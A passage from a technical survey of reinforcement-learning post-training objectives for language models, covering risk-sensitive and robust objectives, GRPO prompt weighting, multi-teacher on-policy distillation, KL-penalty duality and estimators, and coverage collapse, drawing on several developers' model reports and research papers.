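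One rule in *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives bad outcomes slightly less weight than their frequency would, whereas a robust objective would give them more. DeepSeek generates a large batch of rollouts and then updates the model several times, so some rollouts come from a model that has since changed. The rule drops such a rollout from the update if the change is large and the rollout scored below its group's mean, but keeps equally outdated rollouts that scored above the mean. DeepSeek reports that this makes training more stable in some settings, and argues that very outdated failures can mislead the model.

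### Rules that resemble a worst case

Microsoft AI's safety reward is the closest thing to a worst-case rule in the six reports. During helpfulness and safety training, several judges and a reward model score each response, and Microsoft AI normally takes a weighted average of their scores. But if a safety judge finds that a response violates policy, the response gets the minimum reward regardless of its other scores. Microsoft AI explains that an average wouldn't be enough because, in an audit of rollouts, the reward model gave 87.8% of the responses that violated policy a score of at least 3 out of 5.

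For other prompts, Microsoft ranks its criteria by importance. A less important reward counts only when all rollouts in the group tie on the more important one, so good style can't compensate for failing to follow an instruction.

These rules prevent trade-offs within a response, but the objective still averages over responses, so 99 excellent answers can offset one dangerous one.

I would not count Microsoft's safety rule as an explicit robust objective. Our test requires a change to the original reward that makes low values of that reward count for more. Microsoft states both an original reward and a change to it, but the change depends on a separate safety verdict and often overrides a high score. The rule therefore corrects errors in the reward model, much as a unit test catches a plausible but broken program. I would not count Microsoft's honesty reward either. It penalizes confident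 falsehoods most and treats declining to answer as neutral, but the objective then averages these rewards in the usual way. A reader who counts the safety rule would put the total at one report in six.

*Kimi K2.5* has a formula that takes a maximum over bad cases, but it measures time. Moonshot AI trains a model to split a task among subagents that run in parallel, and limits the number of steps the whole job may take. At each stage, the count includes the steps of the slowest subagent, since the others must wait for it. The reward for the answer contains no such maximum.

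The count of robust or risk-sensitive objectives is zero in six, but the evidence is uneven. Microsoft, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek (for V3.2) give the formulas for their reinforcement learning objectives, and all four are averages. For V4, DeepSeek only names GRPO and refers to its earlier settings. Xiaomi describes its teachers' tasks and rewards but doesn't give their loss, so the teachers are unclassified and the count includes only Xiaomi's distillation loss.

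The survey does not include the reports on Kimi K3, Nemotron 3 Ultra, Olmo 3 or the latest Qwen, MiniMax and Mistral models. It covers only five developers, so it could miss even a common practice. If 45% of open developers used an explicit robust objective, a random sample of five would still include none of them about one time in twenty. These five are also not a random sample, because four of the six reports build on the same algorithm.

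### Multi-teacher on-policy distillation

Training one model on many domains at once can improve it in one domain while making it worse in another, which Xiaomi calls the "see-saw" effect. To address this, Xiaomi trains specialist models separately and then combines them into one model through multi-teacher on-policy distillation, as DeepSeek does in V4.

The student model first writes a rollout for a prompt. The developer then sends the rollout to the teacher for that domain, which computes how probable it would have found each token. In the version that Zhipu AI uses at the end of GLM-5's training, the difference takes the place of the advantage:

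$$A_{t} = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ and the update makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student 0.4, the advantage is about −1.39 and the update makes the token less likely. The student gets a correction at every token, whereas a unit test would give one number for a whole program. The student also learns from its own mistakes, which it would not do if it only imitated the teacher's text.

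On average, this update reduces the KL divergence from the student to the teacher. DeepSeek writes the objective for V4, with teachers $\pi_{E_1},\dots,\pi_{E_N}$, as a loss to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

The loss as printed is a weighted average, so it fails the test. DeepSeek typically sets each weight $w_i$ by the importance of the specialist, whereas a worst-group objective would shift the weights during training towards the domain where the student does worst.

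Other developers vary the details. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists. Each prompt goes to only one of them, and the entire objective is a KL divergence of this kind. *Micius-Flash* (2026) uses four teachers and reverses the direction of the divergence, so that the average over tokens is weighted by the teacher's probabilities. Microsoft instead merges its specialists by fine-tuning, then finishes with a short round of reinforcement learning.

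The number of possible next tokens the loss compares matters for rare mistakes. DeepSeek compares the whole vocabulary, because estimates from the sampled token alone are noisy and often make training unstable. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds DeepSeek unusually explicit about this problem. Micius-Flash compares the teacher's 32 most probable tokens and groups the rest together. That limits the total probability of unlikely tokens, but the loss can't distinguish harmful tokens from harmless ones within that group.

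Distillation can only transfer the teacher's risk sensitivity to the student, however precisely the two are compared. A student that matches its teacher perfectly will make the same mistakes equally often.

### Whether specialists protect weak domains

Even without a worst-group objective, this method arguably protects weak domains while the specialists are trained, because each specialist learns only its own domain and the developer does not have to trade, say, legal questions against programming. The trade-off returns during distillation, when a single student must match all the teachers and its loss again averages over domains.

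The results in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* don't support Xiaomi's claim that its method "preserves peak performance of the strongest teacher across all domains". Across twelve benchmarks, the student beats the best teacher on eight and falls behind on four, and it trails by about 0.2 points on average. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, it is 6.3 points behind, and distillation closed less than a third of the original gap. In creative writing, the best teacher was the student's own earlier version, and distillation lowered the score from 90.1 to 86.2.

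A later paper on the same method, *MOPD* (2026), reports that the student matches or exceeds its teacher on most benchmarks, though it could still do clearly worse on a few. The paper also shows that a stronger teacher doesn't always improve a weak domain. When the researchers switched from a mathematics teacher that shared the student's origin to a stronger outside model, training became unstable, and one version collapsed after about 18 steps.

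Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Open-MOPD*. They fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on three domains, trained a teacher for each by reinforcement learning, and distilled the teachers into one student. The student kept only 35.6% of the teachers' average gain. The paper's scores imply that it kept about 53% of the teacher's gain in mathematics, 40% in programming and 23% in instruction following. Training one model by reinforcement learning on all three domains together worked better, at 49.3%. This is some evidence against DeepSeek's suggestion that distillation avoids the performance losses of mixed training, although DeepSeek's V4-Pro is several hundred times larger and its distillation loss is more precise.

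Disagreement between the teachers is probably not the explanation. Gao and colleagues found strong disagreement on only 0.62% of tokens, and removing the tokens with the most disagreement made the results worse.

The main problem was that answers in mathematics and programming averaged about 10,500 tokens, while those in instruction following averaged 409. Because the loss averaged over tokens, instruction following supplied 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the training signal by token count, an unintended weighting.

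Microsoft's fine-tuning mixture is similarly imbalanced, with helpfulness and safety making up 33% of its examples but 2% of its tokens. Microsoft AI says this does no harm in practice. That may be true, but the final round of reinforcement learning targets safety, unnecessary refusals and style, so it could repair damage from fine-tuning.

Gao and colleagues gave each domain an equal share of the loss, shifted weight during training towards domains where the student was still far from its teacher, and recalculated the student's probabilities before each update. Together, these three changes raised the recovered gain from 35.6% to 83.4%. The student kept about 71% of the gain in mathematics, 84% in instruction following and all of it in programming.

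The second change meets the test for an explicit robust objective because it gives a lagging domain more weight than its share of the data. It is not included in the count because it comes from an academic experiment, not a developer's model report. Which domain receives the extra weight depends on how lag is measured. Gao and colleagues used the average gap per token between student and teacher, which was largest for programming and smallest for instruction following. By benchmark score, however, instruction following had lost the most. It recovered under equal shares, while the adaptive method gave most of the extra weight to programming.

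Xiaomi has since added different protections in MiMo-V2.5, according to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026). Training combines the teacher's advantage with one from an outcome reward, so the student can surpass its teachers. It also uses a frozen copy of the student as a teacher on prompts where the other teachers would push the student toward unfamiliar outputs. This guards against regressions like the one in creative writing, but only on the prompts that the developer assigns to the frozen copy.

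## What theory says about regularised and risk-sensitive objectives

The objectives in the six model reports are averages, but some can also be written in another mathematical form. A KL-penalised average equals a worst case over errors in the reward, and dividing by the standard deviation, as Microsoft does, gives some prompts more weight than others. Both results depend on the assumptions used to derive them.

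### The KL penalty as a guard against reward errors

Suppose the developer's reward $r(y)$ for a response to some prompt may be wrong, and the true reward is $r(y) - \Delta(y)$. A positive $\Delta$ means that the developer overrates the response. Consider only errors that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}\big] \le 1$$

where $\beta$ is the coefficient of the KL penalty. Now define $q(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}$. The condition means that the values of $q$ sum to at most 1. Solving for the error gives $\Delta(y) = \beta\log\big(q(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$, so the average error on the policy's own responses is

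$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta] = \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\Big]$$

The last expectation is never negative when $q$ sums to at most 1, and it is zero when $q = \pi$. The average error is therefore at most $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, and one error in the set reaches that limit. Subtracting it from the average reward gives

$$\min_{\Delta}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r - \Delta] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

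The right-hand side is the ordinary KL-penalised objective, and the underlying identity is Donsker-Varadhan duality. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives the same set of errors for a wider family of penalties and describes an imaginary adversary who picks the worst error from that set.

As Lambert explains in *Lecture 10*, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If two responses have rewards 1 and 0, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and $\beta = 0.5$, then the best policy gives the good response a probability of 0.88. The worst reward error lowers the good response's reward by 0.28 and raises the other's by 0.72, so both end up at 0.72 and the policy gains nothing by shifting probability between them. The value of the KL-penalised objective is also 0.72.

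The set mainly contains errors on responses that the reference model rarely writes. Suppose 1% of its responses to a prompt flatter the user, and the reward overrates all of them by the same amount. With $\beta = 0.1$, the condition allows an overrating of at most $0.1\times\ln 100 \approx 0.46$. If half of the responses flatter the user, the limit falls to 0.07. The penalty therefore guards reasonably well against strange text that happens to score well, but poorly against faults that the reference model already has.

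Even those limits apply only if the reward heavily underrates the other responses. If it overrates some responses and rates the rest correctly, the average of the exponentials exceeds 1 and the error lies outside the set. We can bring the error inside by subtracting a constant from every $\Delta$. This doesn't change which policy is best, but it lowers the guaranteed reward by the same constant.

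The set also leaves out every bad case that does not concern the reward. Prompts keep their training frequencies, the environment behaves as it did in training, and the objective still averages over the policy's good and bad samples. The result requires the reference model to give some probability to every response the policy can write, since otherwise the divergence is infinite. It holds for a whole response treated as one action, and Brekelmans and colleagues extend it to many steps. As $\beta$ goes to zero, which removes the penalty, the set shrinks until it allows no overrating. Four of the six objectives in the earlier comparison either omit the KL penalty or use it only in some domains, so this guarantee covers them at most in part.

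I think another result in the same paper counts against calling the penalty a robust objective. Instead of penalising the policy's distance from a reference model that gives every response equal probability, a developer can reward the policy for randomness (an entropy bonus). The two objectives differ only by a constant and have the same best policy. Yet Brekelmans and colleagues show that the adversary can only raise rewards under the entropy bonus, while under the KL penalty it lowers some of them. The set of errors the adversary can choose from therefore depends on how we write the objective, even when the trained model is the same.

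### Distributionally robust optimisation and the entropic measure

The same argument works when the adversary changes the distribution of outcomes and leaves the reward alone. Let $P$ be the distribution of the reward $Z$ in training. The adversary picks another distribution $Q$ to make the average reward low, but pays for moving away from $P$:

$$\min_Q\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[Z] + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\}$$

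Write $M = \mathbb{E}_P[e^{-\lambda Z}]$, and let $Q^*$ be the distribution that multiplies each outcome's probability by $e^{-\lambda Z}/M$. Substituting $Q^*$ into the definition of the divergence gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[Z] + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) = \tfrac{1}{\lambda}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\log M$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $Q$, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $Q = Q^*$. This leaves $-\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{-\lambda Z}]$, the entropic risk measure.

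For example, at $\lambda = 2$ the adversary raises policy B's chance of failure from 0.10 to 0.45, which lowers the average reward to 0.55. Adding the 0.20 penalty for this change gives 0.75, the entropic value that we found for B earlier. If the developer sets a maximum distance $\delta$ instead of a penalty, the worst-case average reward is the largest value of $\rho_\lambda(Z) - \delta/\lambda$ over all positive $\lambda$.

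The derivation needs $M$ to be finite, which bounded rewards ensure. It also assumes that $Q$ only reweights outcomes that already occur under $P$. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) points out that when $P$ is a training set, every $Q$ is a reweighting of the same training examples. A developer who has no Welsh prompts about medication, for example, gets no protection on such prompts from any value of $\lambda$.

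Together, the two dualities make it hard to classify objectives by equivalence, because the same KL-penalised objective is both robust to errors in the reward and risk-seeking over the reference model's reward. The second property follows from its best attainable value, $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]$, which is the entropic measure of the reference model's reward at a risk-seeking parameter, $\lambda = -1/\beta$.

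### With a 0-or-1 reward, only the pass rate counts

When rewards are 0 or 1, the pass rate $p$ on a prompt determines the reward distribution, so any risk measure that depends only on that distribution is a function $h(p)$. The mean gives $h(p) = p$, the entropic measure gives $-\frac{1}{\lambda}\log(1 - p + p\,e^{-\lambda})$, and CVaR gives $\max\{0,\, 1-(1-p)/\alpha\}$.

If $h$ is strictly increasing, the best policy for a single prompt is the same as under the mean, and the measure can matter only when the developer averages over prompts. The objective is then $\mathbb{E}_x[h(p_x)]$, and its gradient is

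$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_x[h(p_x)] = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h'(p_x)\,\nabla_\theta\, p_x\big]$$

The slope $h'(p_x)$ is the weight on prompt $x$. CVaR at 10% is not strictly increasing, because both it and its gradient are zero up to a pass rate of 0.9.

Davis and Recht (2025) argue in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that if the model is flexible enough to reach a pass rate of 1 on every prompt, every increasing $h$ has the same optimum, and the choice of $h$ affects only the path training takes to reach it. They compare this to choosing between two standard losses for a classifier that can separate its training data perfectly. The choice of $h$ does affect the final model when the model cannot succeed on every prompt or when training stops early, and both are usual in practice.

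The result holds only if rewards are either 0 or 1 and the risk measure is applied to each prompt separately. It fails if the reward includes a length penalty, partial credit or a KL penalty, because two policies with equal pass rates can then have different reward distributions. If the developer instead applies CVaR to the pooled rollouts from all prompts, the reward is still 0 or 1, but the measure depends only on the average pass rate. It then either ranks policies as the mean does or doesn't distinguish between them.

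### How much weight each prompt gets

Developers rarely write down $h$, but their algorithms imply one. Davis and Recht show that plain policy gradient (REINFORCE, which multiplies the gradient of each rollout's log-probability by its reward) has $h(p) = p$. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, with equal total weight for each prompt, has an $h$ close to $\log p$. GRPO with division by the standard deviation has an $h$ close to $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, whose slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by the variance instead would give the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

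The table adds the entropic measure and CVaR, with weights computed from their formulas. Only the ratios within a row matter, since the learning rate compensates for the overall scale.

| Objective on each prompt | Weight at $p=0.1$ | Weight at $p=0.5$ | Weight at $p=0.9$ | Attitude to risk across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | Neutral |
| Division by the standard deviation | 3.33 | 2 | 3.33 | Averse below 0.5, seeking above |
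| Log of the pass rate | 10 | 2 | 1.11 | Averse |
| Division by the variance | 11.1 | 4 | 11.1 | Averse below 0.5, seeking above |
| Entropic, averse over responses ($\lambda = 2$) | 0.47 | 0.76 | 1.95 | Seeking |
| Entropic, seeking over responses ($\lambda = -2$) | 1.95 | 0.76 | 0.47 | Averse |
| CVaR at 10% over responses | 0 | 0 | 0 just below, 10 just above | Seeking |

An objective is risk-averse across prompts if the weight it gives a prompt falls as the pass rate rises, because it then scores even results higher than uneven ones with the same average. The log of the pass rate has this property at every pass rate. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, produces it only on hard prompts. With two prompts, the resulting objective scores pass rates of 0.3 and 0.3 higher than 0.1 and 0.5, but it also scores 0.5 and 0.9 higher than 0.7 and 0.7. GRPO is therefore not risk-averse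 across prompts in general, although it gives a prompt at 0.1 more weight than one at 0.5.

In the entropic rows, risk aversion over the responses to one prompt becomes risk seeking across prompts, because the model has the best chance of removing its last failures on prompts it nearly always solves. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the opposite setting in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*. Their objective, which they call risk-seeking, puts more weight on hard prompts. A developer who worries about the prompts where the model does worst may therefore want an objective that is risk-seeking over the responses to each prompt.

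Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, seem to contradict the table. They add up the absolute advantages in a GRPO group of size $G$ and get $2G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which peaks at a pass rate of 0.5, where the table has GRPO's lowest weight. With ten rollouts, one success gives a total of 6 and five successes give 10. The two results measure different things. The table's weight multiplies the gradient of the pass rate, and that gradient is itself small near 0 and 1. If a single score $z$ controls the pass rate through $p = \sigma(z)$, the pass rate changes at the rate $p(1-p)$. Multiplying by the weights gives the actual push on the score:

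| Objective | Push at $p=0.1$ | Push at $p=0.5$ | Push at $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Division by the standard deviation | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Log of the pass rate | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Dividing by the standard deviation shifts effort towards hard prompts compared with the plain mean, but prompts of middling difficulty still get the largest updates. Only the log objective gives hard prompts larger updates than middling ones.

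The theory does not determine which weights a developer should choose. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any $h$ to the plain mean. Yu and colleagues tried shifting GRPO's weights towards hard problems and towards easy ones in mathematics training. Favouring hard problems gave the best results on AIME 2025, a difficult competition, while favouring easy ones gave slightly better results on two easier tests when the model had a single try.

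The exact weights also require many rollouts, fresh samples at each update and no filtering. With $M$ rollouts per prompt, Davis and Recht's formula for fine-tuning on correct answers implies a weight of $\big(1-(1-p)^M\big)/p$, which is at most $M$. At a pass rate of 0.01 with eight rollouts, the weight is 7.7, compared with 100 for the exact log objective. Microsoft's filter changes the weights more, setting them to zero for pass rates outside 0.1 to 0.8.

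These implied objectives don't change the count of explicit robust objectives, because the test applies to the formula the developer wrote. Designers usually present the division as a way to reduce noise.

### The sampling cost of a tail objective

CVaR discards most of the rollouts, a practical drawback that is not obvious from the formula for $h$. At $\alpha = 10\%$, only the worst tenth contribute to the estimate, so a developer who generates 32 rollouts per prompt learns from about three. If tail rollouts are independent and about as variable as the rest, the noise in the gradient is roughly $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.2$ times that of the plain mean, and restoring the original precision would take about 320 rollouts per prompt.

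With 0-or-1 rewards, the three worst rollouts may contain no information. On a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5, all three are failures with the same score as the other failures, so the objective is flat. On a prompt with a pass rate of 0.95, where CVaR does have a slope, a group of 32 contains no failure 19% of the time. Taking the worst tenth of a large batch would supply thousands of rollouts, but pooling either reduces the objective to the plain mean or makes it flat, as shown above. Graded rewards weaken this objection, but the objective still uses only a tenth of the data.

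The entropic measure uses every rollout, so it avoids the hard cut-off. But its weights grow exponentially as the reward falls, so at high $\lambda$ a few bad rollouts again dominate the estimate.

### Coverage collapse and reference resets

So far we have assumed that the optimiser finds the best policy, but it may not. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's coverage of a prompt by the expected number of samples until it writes a best possible response. If one in five of its responses is that good, the number is 5. In training on rewards, the model can learn only from responses it samples, so training slows as this number rises.

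Average reward can rise while the best response becomes rarer. Suppose the model gives the best response (reward 1) a probability of 10%, a decent one (reward 0.9) 70% and a bad one (reward 0) 20%, and each response has its own adjustable score. One step of plain policy gradient with a learning rate of 0.2 raises the average reward from 0.730 to 0.737, but the probability of the best response falls to 9.94% as that of the decent one rises to 70.9%. Because the decent response is common and better than average, its score rises the most, which lowers the probability of the other two.

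Huang and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt in which the starting model needs at most 6 samples on average to produce a best response. They prove that during training this number grows exponentially in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward gap the developer will accept at the end, and that training needs exponentially many steps to recover. They call this coverage collapse. It occurs even with exact gradients, so sampling noise isn't the cause. Drawing several responses from the starting model and keeping the best would have solved the same problem with little compute.

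A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent the collapse. The penalty must be weak for the policy to come within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward, and a weak penalty counteracts the collapse only after the best response has become exponentially rare. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend a strong penalty together with reference resets, in which the current policy replaces the reference model at intervals. Each round makes a small, safe improvement, and the improvements add up. They prove that if each round comes close enough to its own optimum, the gap in reward after $T$ rounds is at most $\beta\log(2C)/T$, where $C$ is the starting model's average number of samples. The policy also remains at least half as likely as the starting model to write a best response on most prompts, though not all. For 1,000 rounds, the theorem guarantees this on about 82% of prompts.

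Resetting the reference model weakens the KL penalty's protection against reward errors. If every round reaches its optimum, the policy after $t$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original reference model. A single training run with a coefficient of $\beta/t$ has the same optimum, so ten rounds at 0.1 are equivalent to one run at 0.01. Huang and colleagues measure success by the same reward that the policy maximises, so over-optimisation cannot arise in their theory. Their advice to reset the reference makes sense with an exact checker, but with a reward model it gives up some of the KL penalty's protection.

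Risk seeking is another remedy for the same problem. Jiang and colleagues prove that in a simple choice among fixed options, a sufficiently risk-seeking update always raises the probability of the best option, though too much risk seeking slows learning. In a simulation with 100 options, they started the policy near an option with a reward of 0.6. The risk-neutral policy stayed there, while policies with a risk parameter of 4 or more reached the option with a reward of 1. This remedy also assumes that the reward is correct, since an update that favours the highest-scoring response will also favour the most overrated one.

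The collapse theorem shows that a bad case exists in a problem built for the purpose, so we should not treat it as a forecast for large models. The full guarantees for resets, including the number of training steps, assume that the network's internal features stay fixed, the reward is linear in those features, and the model gives a single response instead of acting over many steps.

### Why reweighting can fail

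Weighting prompts, groups or examples can also have no effect, as Sagawa and colleagues found with image classifiers that fitted nearly all their training data. Zhai and colleagues explain why, using a linear model with more parameters than training examples.

Suppose a linear model has three parameters, all starting at zero, and is trained on two examples. The first has input $(1,0,0)$ and target 1, and the second has input $(0,1,1)$ and target 2. Many parameter settings fit both examples, such as $(1,2,0)$. But each gradient step moves the parameters only along the inputs, so the second and third parameters stay equal, and the only perfect fit that training can reach is $(1,1,1)$. Giving the second example ten times the weight changes the path and speed of training, but not the solution it reaches.

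The theorem covers any scheme that reweights examples during training, including most forms of DRO. It assumes squared loss, linearly independent inputs, and training that continues until the error vanishes. Zhai and colleagues extend it to very wide neural networks if the example weights settle at positive values and the learning rate is small. They also show that a regulariser helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data, which agrees with what Sagawa and colleagues found.

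Whether reweighting works may also depend on the loss function. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) notes that earlier failures of reweighting in neural networks all involved losses with exponential tails, such as cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning, so reweighting may fail there too unless the developer changes the loss.

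How far this applies to post-training depends on whether the model fits all its training data. A reward model trained for many passes over a small set of comparisons might. A model trained with reinforcement learning usually doesn't, because it generates new rollouts during training and many prompts remain below a pass rate of 1. In the distillation experiment by Gao and colleagues, for example, changes that included reweighting the domains helped a student that could not match all its teachers. Weights matter most when the model still has to give up performance on some prompts to improve on others, and they have less effect on prompts it has already mastered.

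## Ablations of the KL penalty and the limits that replaced it

The KL penalty guards against some reward errors, but several developers now train without it. Some dropped it because rewards rose faster without it, and one because training ran out of memory. Most have added other limits on how the model changes, but these deal with different problems.

### From a controller to a fixed coefficient to none

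In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI published the first experiments that fine-tuned a language model on human preferences. They did not fix the coefficient $\beta$. As Lambert explains, they chose a target for the divergence and let a controller adjust $\beta$ during training:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta_{\text{old}}\Big(1 + 0.1\,\max\big\{-0.2,\;\min\{0.2,\; d/d^{*} - 1\}\big\}\Big)$$

Here $d$ is the current divergence and $d^{*}$ is the target. If the divergence is 50% above the target, the formula caps the excess at 0.2 and $\beta$ rises by 2%. Doubling $\beta$ takes about 35 such steps. Runs with different random seeds ended at the same divergence, which made experiments easier to compare.

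By 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic were reporting fixed coefficients, 0.02 for InstructGPT and 0.001 for Anthropic's assistant. A fixed coefficient lets the divergence vary, whereas the controller had adjusted the coefficient to hold divergence near a target. Many recipes for training on verifiable rewards later removed the penalty. Lambert shows one such run, in which the Allen Institute for AI trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with GRPO for about a million episodes. The reward climbed while the divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated, a pattern he considers healthy.

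The KL penalty can change which response training favours. Suppose response 1 has a reward of 1.0 and response 2 has 0.8. The policy gives response 1 a log-probability of −40 and the reference model gives it −60, a difference of 20. For response 2 they give −50 and −52, a difference of 2. With $\beta = 0.02$, the penalised rewards are $1.0 - 0.4 = 0.6$ and $0.8 - 0.04 = 0.76$, so training favours response 2. With $\beta = 0.001$, they are 0.98 and about 0.80, so training still favours response 1.

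The differences add up over tokens, which makes $\beta$ hard to set for long answers. If a 10,000-token chain of reasoning has an average difference of 0.01 per token, the total is 100. At $\beta = 0.02$ the penalty is 2, twice the maximum reward from a checker that scores answers 0 or 1. *DeepSeek-V3.2* avoids this by averaging the penalty over the tokens of each response.

### What developers found without it

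DeepSeek weakens the penalty or omits it in some domains, such as mathematics, because this can improve performance. It presents this as practical experience and gives no scores with the claim. Zhipu AI's reasoning stage builds on an earlier method that included a KL term, and *GLM-5* says only that the team removed the term "to accelerate RL improvement". Neither statement includes how much the penalty reduced reward, or whether the model behaved worse in other ways without it.

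Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TMAX*, trained models with 2 to 27 billion parameters to carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal. They used 13,565 generated tasks, 32 rollouts per prompt, and up to 64 tool calls per rollout. Lambert, a co-author, reports that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team set its coefficient, $\beta$, to zero. Instability increased when the model took more than 10 turns in a rollout and was absent below 5.

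How the team chose its final models may have favoured this decision. Ivison and colleagues evaluate each run every 100 steps and report the checkpoint that scores highest on the Terminal-Bench Lite benchmark. A collapse late in training does little harm if the developer can use an earlier checkpoint. A developer who needs a long run to keep improving would have more reason to accept a lower reward in exchange for stability.

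Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026) dropped the KL penalty in *Aryabhata 2* because the policy and the reference model did not both fit in the memory of their two H100 GPUs. They work at PhysicsWallah, an Indian education company, and trained GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model, on examination questions.

The memory problem is a little surprising because Rastogi and colleagues froze the original weights and trained only small added components, which made up 0.15% of all parameters. Switching those components off restores the original model, so in principle they could have computed the penalty without storing a second copy, though this would have taken extra computation. Even so, they left the penalty out because of an engineering constraint, so its absence isn't evidence of how the company weighed the risk of a wrong reward.

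### How the penalty is estimated

An ablation can also give a misleading result if the software computes the penalty badly. Nobody can sum over every possible response, so training software estimates the divergence from the tokens that the model sampled. Let $q$ be the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's. Two common estimates are

$$K_1 = -\log q, \qquad K_3 = q - 1 - \log q$$

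Suppose there are two possible tokens. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, while the reference model gives them 0.25 and 0.75. $K_1$ is 0.69 when the policy samples the first token and −0.41 when it samples the second. $K_3$ is 0.19 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Both average 0.14, the true divergence, but $K_3$ varies much less.

An estimate of the KL penalty can be right on average and still give the wrong gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared subtracting the estimate from the reward as a fixed number with adding it to the loss and differentiating it. With $K_1$ in the loss, the penalty's expected gradient is the average of $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ over the policy's own samples, which equals the gradient of the sum of all probabilities. That sum is always 1, so the penalty's gradient is zero on average and contributes only noise.

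Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with all four combinations:

| Estimate | Place | Average gradient of the penalty | Training on fresh rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| $K_1$ | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| $K_3$ | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| $K_3$ | Loss, as is usual in GRPO | That of a different divergence | Stable |

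They then compared the two stable versions after 250 training steps, with $\beta = 0.05$. For Qwen, $K_1$ in the reward beat $K_3$ in the loss by a relative average of 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain, and by a relative 6.21% on mathematics. For Llama, the relative gain from $K_1$ was larger within the training domain (15.94%) than outside it (3.65%).

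The 19% figure compares two ways of computing a penalty, so it doesn't show that a penalty is better than none. In the same experiments, raising the penalty coefficient $\beta$ made performance worse, and when the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the run without any penalty did best.

The penalty did help when the rollouts were out of date. In asynchronous training, one group of machines generates rollouts while another updates the model, so the model learns from text written by an older version of itself. Shah and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic game at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, roughly the number of updates by which the rollouts may lag. With $\beta = 0.005$, training remained stable under both versions of the penalty that had been stable on fresh rollouts, but not without a penalty. Qwen2.5-7B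 showed the same pattern on mathematics at level 10.

This agrees with the terminal-agent result on stability, but the two teams disagree on whether the stability was worth having. Their set-ups may explain why. Ivison and colleagues already had another rule for handling outdated tokens, so a KL penalty had less to fix. Their tasks also ran to 65,536 tokens, compared with at most 4,096 in the arithmetic game.

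DeepSeek kept $K_3$ in the loss but corrected it. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy gives it 0.001, so their ratio is $q = 100$. The uncorrected gradient pushes the token's log-probability up with a weight of $q - 1 = 99$, and one such token can dominate an update. DeepSeek multiplies the estimate by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. When that ratio is 1, differentiating the product gives a weight of $\log q \approx 4.6$. In older experiments that found the penalty harmful, some of the harm may therefore have come from the faulty estimate as well as from staying close to the reference model.

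### Limits on drift from the sampling policy

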